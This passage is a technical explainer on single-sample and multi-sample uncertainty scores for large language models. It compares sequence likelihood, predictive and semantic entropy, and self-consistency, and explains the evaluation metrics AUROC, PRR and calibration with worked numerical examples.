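# Single-sample and multi-sample uncertainty estimation for large language models, and when sampling fails to beat sequence likelihood

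## What an uncertainty score is and how it is tested

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty score is a number assigned to an answer, and it should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Software can use the score to withhold an answer, pass a question to a person, or stop an action before it takes effect. Stopping actions matters most for function calls, which are structured outputs that name a software function and its arguments, because a mistaken call can move money or delete data.

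Single-sample methods compute an uncertainty score from one generated output. Multi-sample methods have the model answer the same prompt several times, often ten, and measure how much the outputs agree. They take several times more computation, and researchers disagree about when the extra outputs produce a better score.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into positive probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Picking a token from this distribution is a separate decision. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic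 Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model supplies the whole distribution and no single "best" word.

The probability of a complete output y for a prompt x, its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It gives the same output every time, but not necessarily the most probable one. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an output with probability 0.30, although the best output that begins with B has probability 0.36. Beam search lowers this risk by keeping the k most probable partial outputs at each step. With k = 2,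 it would keep both A and B and find the more probable output.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Dividing every logit by a number T, called the temperature, changes these probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 1 the draws follow the model's own distribution, and as T approaches zero they approach greedy decoding. Over many steps, samples tend to differ from the greedy output even when each top token is a clear favourite. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling at T = 1 reproduces the greedy output about once in 2,900 samples.

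In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. A score built on these probabilities therefore works only to the extent that models give their wrong answers less probability than their right ones, which only experiments can establish.

### What each score needs

Methods differ in how many outputs they use and in whether they need the token probabilities or only the text.

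| | Needs token probabilities | Needs only text |
|---|---|---|
| **One output** | G-NLL, the negative log of the greedy output's sequence likelihood | Verbalised confidence, which the model states when asked |
| **Several outputs** | Predictive entropy (spread over output strings) and semantic entropy (spread over meanings) | Discrete semantic entropy and self-consistency, which count how many samples agree |

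Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, call methods "white-box" if they require access to a model's probabilities or internal states, and "black-box" if they need only the generated text. For many users, the model's provider determines which kind they can use. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods, but could test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with black-box ones because those models do not expose token probabilities. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that text-only sampling requires a temperature above zero, because at zero all the samples are the same and their agreement carries no information.

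### Spread of answers and confidence in one answer

It is one thing to ask how widely a model's possible answers to a prompt vary, and another to ask how likely a particular answer is to be right. Lin and colleagues write uncertainty as U(x), a function of the prompt x alone, and confidence as C(x, s), which also depends on the answer s. Their standard example of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers,

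H = −Σ p(s | x) log p(s | x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Their simplest confidence score is the sequence likelihood p(s | x) of the one answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of France". Entropy requires the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible answer, while confidence in "Paris" requires one number. If the model happens to return "Lyon", the entropy stays where it was, since the prompt has not changed, but the likelihood drops.

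Sequence likelihood and entropy can also disagree when the model returns its most probable answer. Suppose this answer has probability 0.6 on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 (in natural logarithms). On the second, forty alternatives have probability 0.01 each, and the entropy is 2.15. The two answers have the same sequence likelihood, but entropy rates the second as much more uncertain. The definitions alone do not establish which score better predicts errors.

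The number of samples a method draws does not determine which of these things its score measures. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) note that the negative log-likelihood of the most probable output is also the min-entropy of the whole distribution, a conservative measure of spread that never exceeds the ordinary entropy. In the example, the min-entropy is 0.51 on both prompts. A method can also draw many samples to judge a single answer. One such score in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), by Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, averages the dissimilarity between the returned answer and each sample.

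Experimenters nevertheless tend to test all these scores by whether they predict that a particular answer is right. Aichberger and colleagues took the greedy answer to each question, labelled it right or wrong, and checked how well each score separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) did the same for function calls in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. They tested the greedy call and drew ten further samples at T = 1 to compute the multi-sample scores. In this design, the extra samples are used only to estimate the uncertainty of the greedy answer, not to replace it.

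The spread of a model's answers is a poor guide to error when a question has several good answers. A well-informed model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may divide its probability between them. As *Why Don't You Know?* sets out, N equally good answers get probability 1/N each, so a correct answer has a negative log-likelihood of log N. The entropy is also log N, so sequence likelihood does not avoid the problem. Ambiguous questions tend to cause the opposite error, because a model may consistently answer only one reading, which makes its uncertainty look low.

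### AUROC

The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong outputs flagged against the share of right outputs flagged by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often a bettor who trusts the score would pick the correct output from such a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that always ranks the wrong output as more uncertain gives 1.

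If three right answers have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.5 scores higher than the right ones at 0.1 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

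AUROC depends on the mix of tasks. Ye and colleagues point out that, unlike accuracy, the AUROC of a pooled set of tasks is not an average of the AUROCs of the individual tasks, and can be lower than any of them. Suppose one task has a right answer with an uncertainty score of 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.2, and another has a right answer with 0.8 and a wrong one with 0.9. Each task has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the wrong answer at 0.2 is ranked as less uncertain than the right answer at 0.8. The pooled AUROC is the relevant one for a system that must apply a single threshold to all its inputs.

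AUROC also requires labelling every output right or wrong, and for free text researchers must choose a rule for doing so. Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers convert graded quality measures into these labels at rather arbitrary cut-offs, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The labelling rule can affect AUROC more than the choice of uncertainty score does. For short answers from a pre-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, Aichberger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.824 for G-NLL when correctness was decided by word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.726 when it was decided by another language model. Under either rule, the AUROCs of all six scores they compared were within 0.05 of one another.

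### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system acts only on its most certain outputs and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs it keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the certainty threshold changes. It shows more directly than AUROC what a user gains. For the five answers above, the risk is 0 if the system keeps only the one or two most certain, 1/3 if it keeps three, 1/4 if it keeps four, and 2/5 if it keeps all five.

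The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, condenses the same information into one number. It starts from a curve of average quality against the share of outputs rejected, and compares the area under that curve with the areas for a random ordering and for a perfect one, the "oracle":

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for the oracle − area for random order)

In the example, approximating the area by the average accuracy over the five possible coverages gives 0.803 for the score, 0.870 for the oracle and 0.600 for random order, so the PRR is 0.75. A PRR of zero means the score does no better than chance. PRR works with graded measures, such as translation quality, as well as with right-or-wrong labels. However, its values depend on how much of the curve the experimenters count. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025)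 stops after rejecting half the outputs, and *Why Don't You Know?* stops after rejecting three quarters.

That comparison also tested how PRR changes when questions have several correct answers. It gave five models 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single correct answer and one with several. With several answers, average PRR fell from 0.580 to 0.417 for sequence likelihood and from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy. These drops are almost equal, so they give no reason to favour either one sample or many on such questions. On one of the five models, however, 7 of the 16 methods did slightly better with several answers.

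Lin and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, to argue that confidence in a given answer predicts its correctness better than the spread of answers to the prompt does. They scored each of 20 sampled answers per question. Answer-specific scores usually did better in this setting, but not always. With LLaMA 2 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, one such score reached 89.75 out of 100, while a prompt-level score built from the same similarities between samples reached 90.21. The design favours answer-specific scores, because a prompt-level score gives all 20 answers to a question the same value. Prompt-level scores don't have this disadvantage when each prompt contributes only its greedy answer.

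With a typical AUROC, filtering out most errors can also mean discarding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that errs on 25% of questions and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average it found in the literature. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct answers. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher.

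### Calibration and the ranking of answers

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outputs are right. About 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The common measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting outputs into bins by confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the outputs. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 60 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.1.

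A calibrated score can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right half the time and assigns 0.5 to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold helps. A score can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated (*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, 2023). For example, a model that assigns 0.51 to every right answer and 0.49 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but its confidence is off by 0.49 each time.

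AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a function g is strictly increasing, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, so every pair keeps its order and every tie remains a tie. Squaring the five uncertainties in the example changes all the numbers but still leaves five of the six pairs correctly ordered. Risk-coverage curves and PRR are unaffected for the same reason. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares five versions of a model's probabilities, one of them unaltered. The ranking measures were identical for all five, but a logarithmic score, which depends on the probabilities themselves, varied by 5.7 nats (units of natural logarithm).

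This makes AUROC convenient for comparing scores on different scales. G-NLL runs from zero to infinity, while self-consistency from ten samples can take at most ten values. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC because the confidences that models state are often on the wrong scale. A developer who needs probabilities can later use questions with known answers to fit a function that converts scores to probabilities, but a strictly increasing function cannot improve the ranking.

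The word "strictly" matters because a rescaling that merges different values into ties can change the AUROC, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes. In the example, merging the scores 0.3 and 0.5 turns a correctly ordered pair into a tie and lowers the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75. The rule also does not cover methods that divide an output's negative log-likelihood by its length in tokens, because the divisor varies between outputs. For example, a two-token answer with a negative log-likelihood of 1.0 ranks as more certain than a ten-token answer with 2.0, but dividing by length gives 0.5 and 0.2, which reverses the order.

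## Sequence likelihood as an uncertainty score

With access to a model's token probabilities, researchers can score an output's uncertainty without generating a second output. They mostly use the sum, the average or the maximum of the tokens' negative log-likelihoods, and these scores can rank the same outputs differently.

### Sum, average and maximum

The negative log-likelihood of a token, −log p, is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. For a greedy output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the negative log-likelihoods are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05 in natural logarithms. G-NLL is their sum, 0.38, which is also the negative log of the output's likelihood, 0.684. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding ten routine tokens of probability 0.99 each.

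| Score | Formula | Three tokens | Thirteen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (G-NLL) | −Σ log pₜ | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Average (log perplexity) | −(1/T) Σ log pₜ | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Maximum | maxₜ (−log pₜ) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average, here 1.14 for three tokens, and it puts outputs in the same order as the average does.

Some papers omit the logarithm from the sequence likelihood score. Vashurin and colleagues define it in LM-Polygraph as 1 − p(y | x). Both 1 − p and −log p rise as p falls, so they give the same ranking and the same AUROC. The logarithm is numerically safer, however. A thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and subtracting that from 1 gives exactly 1 in standard floating-point arithmetic, so very long outputs would all tie.

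A related score, mean token entropy, averages the spread of the next-token distribution over all steps. Unlike G-NLL, it also requires the probabilities of tokens the model did not generate. This extra information made little difference in *Why Don't You Know?*, where the average PRR of mean token entropy on questions with one correct answer was 0.013 higher than that of sequence likelihood.

### What length does to each score

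Each additional token adds to the sum, so long outputs tend to look uncertain. The maximum can also only stay the same or rise as an output grows, since each new token may be less likely than all the earlier ones, while the average can rise or fall.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured these trends by fitting a line to each score against output length, using 2,000 examples per dataset. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from Czech to English, the slope was 0.467 for the sum and −0.070 for perplexity. Dividing by length therefore overcorrected, making longer translations look slightly more certain, presumably because long texts contain many tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding words.

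Whether such a trend is a fault depends on whether longer outputs really are worse. In translation, the researchers found only weak links between length and quality, some positive and some negative. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy clearly fell as solutions got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. An uncertainty score that rises with length on GSM8K therefore reflects a real drop in accuracy.

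Their correction fits the line û = α × length + β and subtracts û from the score, leaving the part that length does not predict. Where quality itself depends on length, they fit a second line to quality and use it to restore that trend. This step requires some examples with known quality. In translation, the correction raised the PRR of the sum by an average of 0.09 under one measure of quality and 0.18 under another. In maths, it did not improve the PRR of the sum, but it raised that of perplexity by 0.09. Apparently, the sum already had about the right dependence on length for maths problems, and dividing by length to compute perplexity had removed it.

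Answer length can also make an uncertainty score look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores on four question sets and four models, with seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Measures of word overlap with a short reference answer often mark correct long answers as wrong. Long answers also get a low sequence likelihood, so they count as uncertain, and this shared bias inflates the AUROC of sequence likelihood. The number of tokens or characters in an answer was a competitive uncertainty score when word overlap determined correctness, but it came last when a language model judged correctness. The language model's judgements also agreed better than word overlap with human labels on 450 answers.

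### Why dividing by length can hurt

Suppose a model answers one question wrongly in a 20-token sentence, giving the token for the wrong name a probability of 0.3 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.98. It answers another question correctly in two tokens, each with a probability of 0.85. The summed negative log-probabilities are 1.59 and 0.33, so G-NLL ranks the wrong answer as more uncertain. The per-token averages are 0.08 and 0.16, which reverses the order because the 19 high-probability tokens pull down the wrong answer's average.

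The sum ranks other pairs incorrectly. A correct answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a sum of 2.02, which is higher than the wrong sentence's sum even though no single token is very uncertain. The maximum ranks both pairs correctly, but it can't distinguish an output with one low-probability token from an output with ten.

In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments, dilution was the more serious problem. They compared G-NLL with its length-normalised version on six models, using two correctness rules for short-phrase answers and one for full-sentence answers. G-NLL had the higher AUROC in all 18 cases. Its lead was at most 0.015 for short phrases but between 0.023 and 0.120 for full sentences, which contain more filler. A language model judged whether the full sentences were correct, so the bias of word-overlap measures can't explain the larger gaps.

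Other comparisons of single-sample scores point the same way. In *Why Don't You Know?*, perplexity had an average PRR of 0.556 on questions with one correct answer, 0.024 below sequence likelihood, and the gap widened to 0.045 on questions with several. For function calls, Ye and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.76 for the sum, 0.72 for the maximum and 0.71 for the average on their combined tasks. Output length alone reached 0.61 there, so part of what the sum captures may be length. (They also tested versions that count only the tokens that decide a call's content.)

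For multi-sample scores, the evidence on length normalisation is mixed. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025), which shares three authors with the G-NLL paper, concludes that length normalisation does harm in practically every setting except a test of whether uncertainty rises when words in the input are shuffled. Its results on question answering are less uniform. G-NLL was among the three best methods in 38% of cases and perplexity in 13%, but length-normalised semantic entropy was among them in 56% and ordinary semantic entropy in 13%. Answer length alone made the top three in 31% of cases, nearly as often as G-NLL.

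*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested normalisation in UMPIRE, another multi-sample score, for models that accept images as well as text. Normalisation changed little on short answers, but on long ones the normalised version outperformed all the other methods. Token probabilities are only part of UMPIRE, which also measures how much the samples differ in meaning. For a score that uses only one output's probabilities, the sum is the better default, except in tasks such as translation, where length varies for reasons unrelated to quality.

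### A baseline without a theory

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) likens sequence likelihood to a 2017 method by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which uses the probability of the predicted class as the classifier's confidence. Finding the most probable output is harder for a language model, because it chooses from an enormous set of possible texts rather than a short list of classes.

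The 2023 paper that introduced the LM-Polygraph software included the score as a baseline called maximum sequence probability. Aichberger and colleagues object that the paper gave neither a theoretical reason for the score nor advice on how to approximate it. In the later LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues still describe it as the simplest baseline of its kind. They warn that it "discards a lot of information" from the model's distribution, but add that scores like it, which need little compute, often perform about as well as those that need more.

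Some of the most influential papers on sampling did not include sequence likelihood as a baseline. According to Aichberger and colleagues, these include the 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar that introduced semantic entropy, and its 2024 successor in *Nature*. Several others included only perplexity or another length-normalised version, which is usually a weaker baseline. These papers therefore left open whether their multi-sample scores could beat the alternative that needs the least compute.

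### From a scoring rule to the most probable output

Aichberger and colleagues (ICLR 2026) give a theoretical reason for using the score. They start from scoring rules, which statisticians use to grade probabilistic forecasts. A scoring rule S(p, y′) assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution p once the outcome y′ is known. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the distribution that generates the outcomes. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

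To apply this to a language model, let w be the model in use and y′ an output sampled from it. Ideally one would compute the penalty of the true distribution of text on such outputs, but nobody knows that distribution. The derivation replaces it with all the models w̃ that could have produced the training data, each weighted by its probability given those data. Total uncertainty is the average penalty over these models and over the sampled outputs. Adding and subtracting the penalty of the model in use splits the total into two parts:

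E[S(p_w̃, y′)] = E[S(p_w, y′)] + E[S(p_w̃, y′) − S(p_w, y′)]

Here E denotes the average. The entropy term, E[S(p_w, y′)], is the model's average penalty on its own outputs. It reflects the randomness of generation, called aleatoric uncertainty. The divergence term reflects how much other plausible models differ from the one in use. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right parameters. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, for classifiers, that better knowledge can reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

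The form of each term depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log p(y′), so the entropy term is the average of −log p over the model's own outputs, which is called predictive entropy. Computing it exactly would require the probability of every possible output, so researchers estimate it from samples.

The zero-one score sets the penalty at 0 if y′ is the most probable output under the distribution in question, and at 1 otherwise. Let y* be the most probable output of the model in use. A sampled output matches y* with probability p(y* | x) and earns a penalty of 1 the rest of the time, so the entropy term is

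1 − p(y* | x).

The score 1 − p(y* | x) depends on only one output. Aichberger and colleagues replace it with −log p(y* | x), which is easier to compute with. Both scores rank outputs in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. They aren't strictly proportional, although the paper writes them that way. Halving a likelihood from 0.5 to 0.25 raises 1 − p by half but doubles −log p.

The quantity −log p(y* | x) is the min-entropy, which belongs to a family of measures called Rényi entropies,

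H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α),

in which a larger α gives more weight to the most probable outcomes. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary entropy, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the min-entropy. The min-entropy can never exceed the ordinary entropy, because ordinary entropy averages −log p over all outputs and the min-entropy is the smallest value in that average.

### What the derivation leaves open

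The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, as *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) points out. Consider a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.7 for heads has an expected penalty of 0.61, and an exaggerated forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.76. Under the zero-one score, both forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.3 because both name heads as the likelier outcome. The zero-one score therefore doesn't penalize a model for inaccurate probabilities as long as its top answer is the most likely one.

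The same weakness appears in the divergence term. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a general formula for this term as a model's highest probability minus the probability it assigns to the other model's top answer. Suppose the model in use assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.1. Another plausible model adds nothing to the divergence if its top answer is also "Paris", whether it assigns that answer 0.35 or 0.95. If its top answer is "Lyon", the divergence is 0.5. This doesn't invalidate the entropy term, 1 − p(y* | x), which still changes with the model's confidence, but it means the theory doesn't guarantee that this confidence is accurate.

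A more basic limit is that the framework accepts any proper scoring rule. The Brier score, a squared-error penalty that is strictly proper, leads to yet another measure. For three outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy terms are:

| Scoring rule | Strictly proper | Entropy term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Yes | −Σ p log p | 0.90 |
| Brier | Yes | 1 − Σ p² | 0.54 |
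| Zero-one | No | 1 − max p | 0.40 |

The Brier term is the probability that two sampled outputs differ, so using it would require sampling again. The derivation gives no reason to expect one row to predict errors better than another. Aichberger and colleagues prefer the zero-one score because its entropy term takes little compute to approximate, and they add a theorem suggesting that it needs fewer samples to estimate than entropy does. These are good practical reasons, and they make G-NLL as legitimate a measure as entropy, but they don't show that it is a better one.

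Aichberger and colleagues also drop the divergence term, since estimating it would require comparing the model with many alternative versions of itself, each with billions of parameters. The remaining score cannot detect errors that the model makes confidently. If the training data repeat a false claim, the model may give that claim a probability near 1, and G-NLL will be close to zero. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness in such cases. Work on predictive and semantic entropy usually drops its divergence term too. Drawing more samples from the same model does not recover the term, because every sample comes from the same parameters.

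Sampling has an advantage when the same answer can be phrased in several ways. The derivation treats outputs as strings of tokens, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as different outcomes. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of three phrasings of the right answer and 0.1 to "Lyon". The most probable string has a negative log-likelihood of 1.20, which suggests considerable doubt, but the meaning "Paris" has a total probability of 0.9 and a negative log-likelihood of only 0.11.

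Aichberger and colleagues show that the zero-one score also works for meanings, where it becomes one minus the probability of the most probable group of outputs with the same meaning. Estimating this requires several outputs, so it loses the computational advantage of using only one. They leave open whether it can be approximated with little computation. Self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is in effect an estimate of that group's probability. Sequence likelihood should therefore do best where an answer has few possible wordings, as with short phrases or code with a fixed syntax.

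Finally, the "true" distribution in the derivation is the one that generated the training text, which includes common misconceptions. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether an output is factually correct.

### Greedy decoding as an approximation

The theory concerns the most probable output, but there are too many candidates to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible outputs of just five tokens. G-NLL instead uses greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step. In the earlier example, the greedy output has a likelihood of 0.30 and the most probable output has 0.36, so G-NLL is 1.20, while the true minimum negative log-likelihood is 1.02.

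G-NLL can overstate the min-entropy but never understate it, because the greedy output is itself one of the candidates and its likelihood can't exceed the maximum. This error can change the ranking of prompts only if its size varies between them. Aichberger and colleagues checked how often greedy decoding misses the maximum in artificial distributions small enough to enumerate, with 20 or 100 possible tokens and outputs of two to four tokens. Greedy decoding found the maximum in all but one of the settings, and in that one a beam search with two beams found it. Real sentences, though, have far more steps at which a greedy choice can go wrong.

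They also tested whether a better approximation gives a better uncertainty score. For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they generated one output by random sampling at various temperatures, by greedy decoding, or by beam search with various numbers of beams. They used the output's negative log-likelihood as the score. Greedy decoding had a significantly higher AUROC than random sampling. Beam search did slightly better than greedy decoding, but it requires more computation as the number of beams grows.

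This order matches the theory, but the gap between greedy decoding and random sampling may have another cause. The experiment followed the procedure of the paper's main tests, which grade the greedy answer, and a random sample can give a different answer. Its likelihood may then predict errors poorly because it belongs to an answer that wasn't graded, as well as because it is a poor estimate of the maximum sequence likelihood. Either way, a single-sample score should use the greedy output, and developers should expect worse results from the likelihood of one random output.

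A wider test, with five beams, six models and three question sets, gives less support to the idea that closer approximations are better. Compared with greedy decoding, beam search slightly raised the AUROC of the single-sample score in 9 of 12 cases on short phrases, but lowered it by 0.028 to 0.058 for all six models on full sentences. Beam search also produced the graded answers, so the answers changed along with the score, and the drop may not mean that the approximation got worse. Still, the test gives no reason to spend extra compute on beam search when the answers are full sentences.

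## Scores from several sampled outputs

Suppose a language model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, giving "Paris" six times, "It's Paris" twice and "Lyon" twice. Suppose also that the model assigns these strings probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which match the sample frequencies. The main multi-sample scores give these outputs different values.

| Score | What it compares | Value | What it needs besides the samples |
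|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Whole strings | 0.95 nats | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings, weighted by likelihood | 0.50 nats | Token probabilities and a test of sameness |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Meanings, weighted by count | 0.50 nats | A test of sameness |
| Self-consistency | Final answers | 0.8 | A way to extract the final answer |
| Dissimilarity to "Paris" | Each sample with the returned answer | 0.2 | A measure of similarity |

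These scores all rise with uncertainty except self-consistency, which falls. The compute such methods need grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026, *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*).

### Entropy over strings

To estimate predictive entropy, the entropy over whole output strings, researchers draw N outputs and average their negative log-likelihoods:

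PE ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | x)

In the example, each "Paris" contributes 0.51 and each of the other four outputs contributes 1.61, which gives an average of 0.95. The method needs no second model, because it never compares the outputs with one another.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, studied this estimator for machine translation and speech recognition. They averaged the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, and used disagreement between the models as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers usually apply the estimator to a single large language model, so they don't get that measure.

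Malinin and Gales divide each output's log-likelihood by its length. They also describe averaging the samples' mean token entropies, which may be more stable with few samples. In practice, they use the outputs of beam search instead of random samples. Beam search returns each string only once, so they weight the strings by their probabilities.

### Entropy over meanings

Entropy over strings counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, just as it does "Paris" and "Lyon". If the two "It's Paris" samples had been "Rome", the score would still be 0.95. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) raised this objection in *Semantic Uncertainty* and proposed semantic entropy, which groups the outputs by meaning before computing entropy.

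The method uses textual entailment to group answers. One text entails another if the second follows from the first, and two answers count as the same if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary because "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the other way around. The method attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, since "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing.

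Kuhn and colleagues compared the samples using DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The algorithm goes through the samples in order and compares each one with a single member of every existing group. A sample joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one. If "Paris" comes first in the example, the ten samples need only ten comparisons, rather than one for each of the 45 possible pairs. Kuhn and colleagues argue that these comparisons add little computation, because the smaller model handles a pair faster than the main model generates one token.

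The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s with meaning c

SE = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

"Paris" and "It's Paris" together have a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" has 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50.

Papers estimate this quantity in different ways. The 2023 paper averages −log p(c | x) over the groups with equal weight, which would give 0.92 in the example. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each group by its probability, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling is needed because the likelihoods are normalised by length, so their sums can exceed one. Rescaling also discards information. Strings with probabilities of 0.06, 0.02 and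 0.02 would still score 0.50, even though they cover only a tenth of the model's distribution.

Repeated strings cause another discrepancy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) and *Semantic Energy* (2025) both write the sum over all sampled outputs, including repeats. Taken literally, that formula counts the probability of "Paris" six times and lowers the score in the example from 0.50 to 0.30. Results for "semantic entropy" in different papers may therefore refer to slightly different scores.

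### Counting samples

Discrete semantic entropy replaces the probability of each group with its share of the samples, so it needs only text:

DSE = −Σ (n_c / N) log(n_c / N)

Here n_c is the number of samples in group c. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version for GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities at the time. On models that exposed them, they found that it performed about as well as the version with likelihoods. The score is coarse, since ten samples allow only about 40 different values. Its maximum is log N, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum to make scores from different numbers of samples comparable. With ten samples, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.22.

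Self-consistency is simpler still. If aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, the score is the share of the most common answer:

SC = maxₐ (1/N) Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A program that compared raw strings would report 0.6 in the example, and one that removed "It's" would report 0.8. No second model is necessary if a program can extract the answers, as it usually can with numbers and multiple-choice letters.

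Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, devised the method to improve answers. A model writes out its reasoning many times, and the most common final answer is used. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on the maths problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that accuracy was higher when more samples agreed, and suggested using agreement as an uncertainty estimate.

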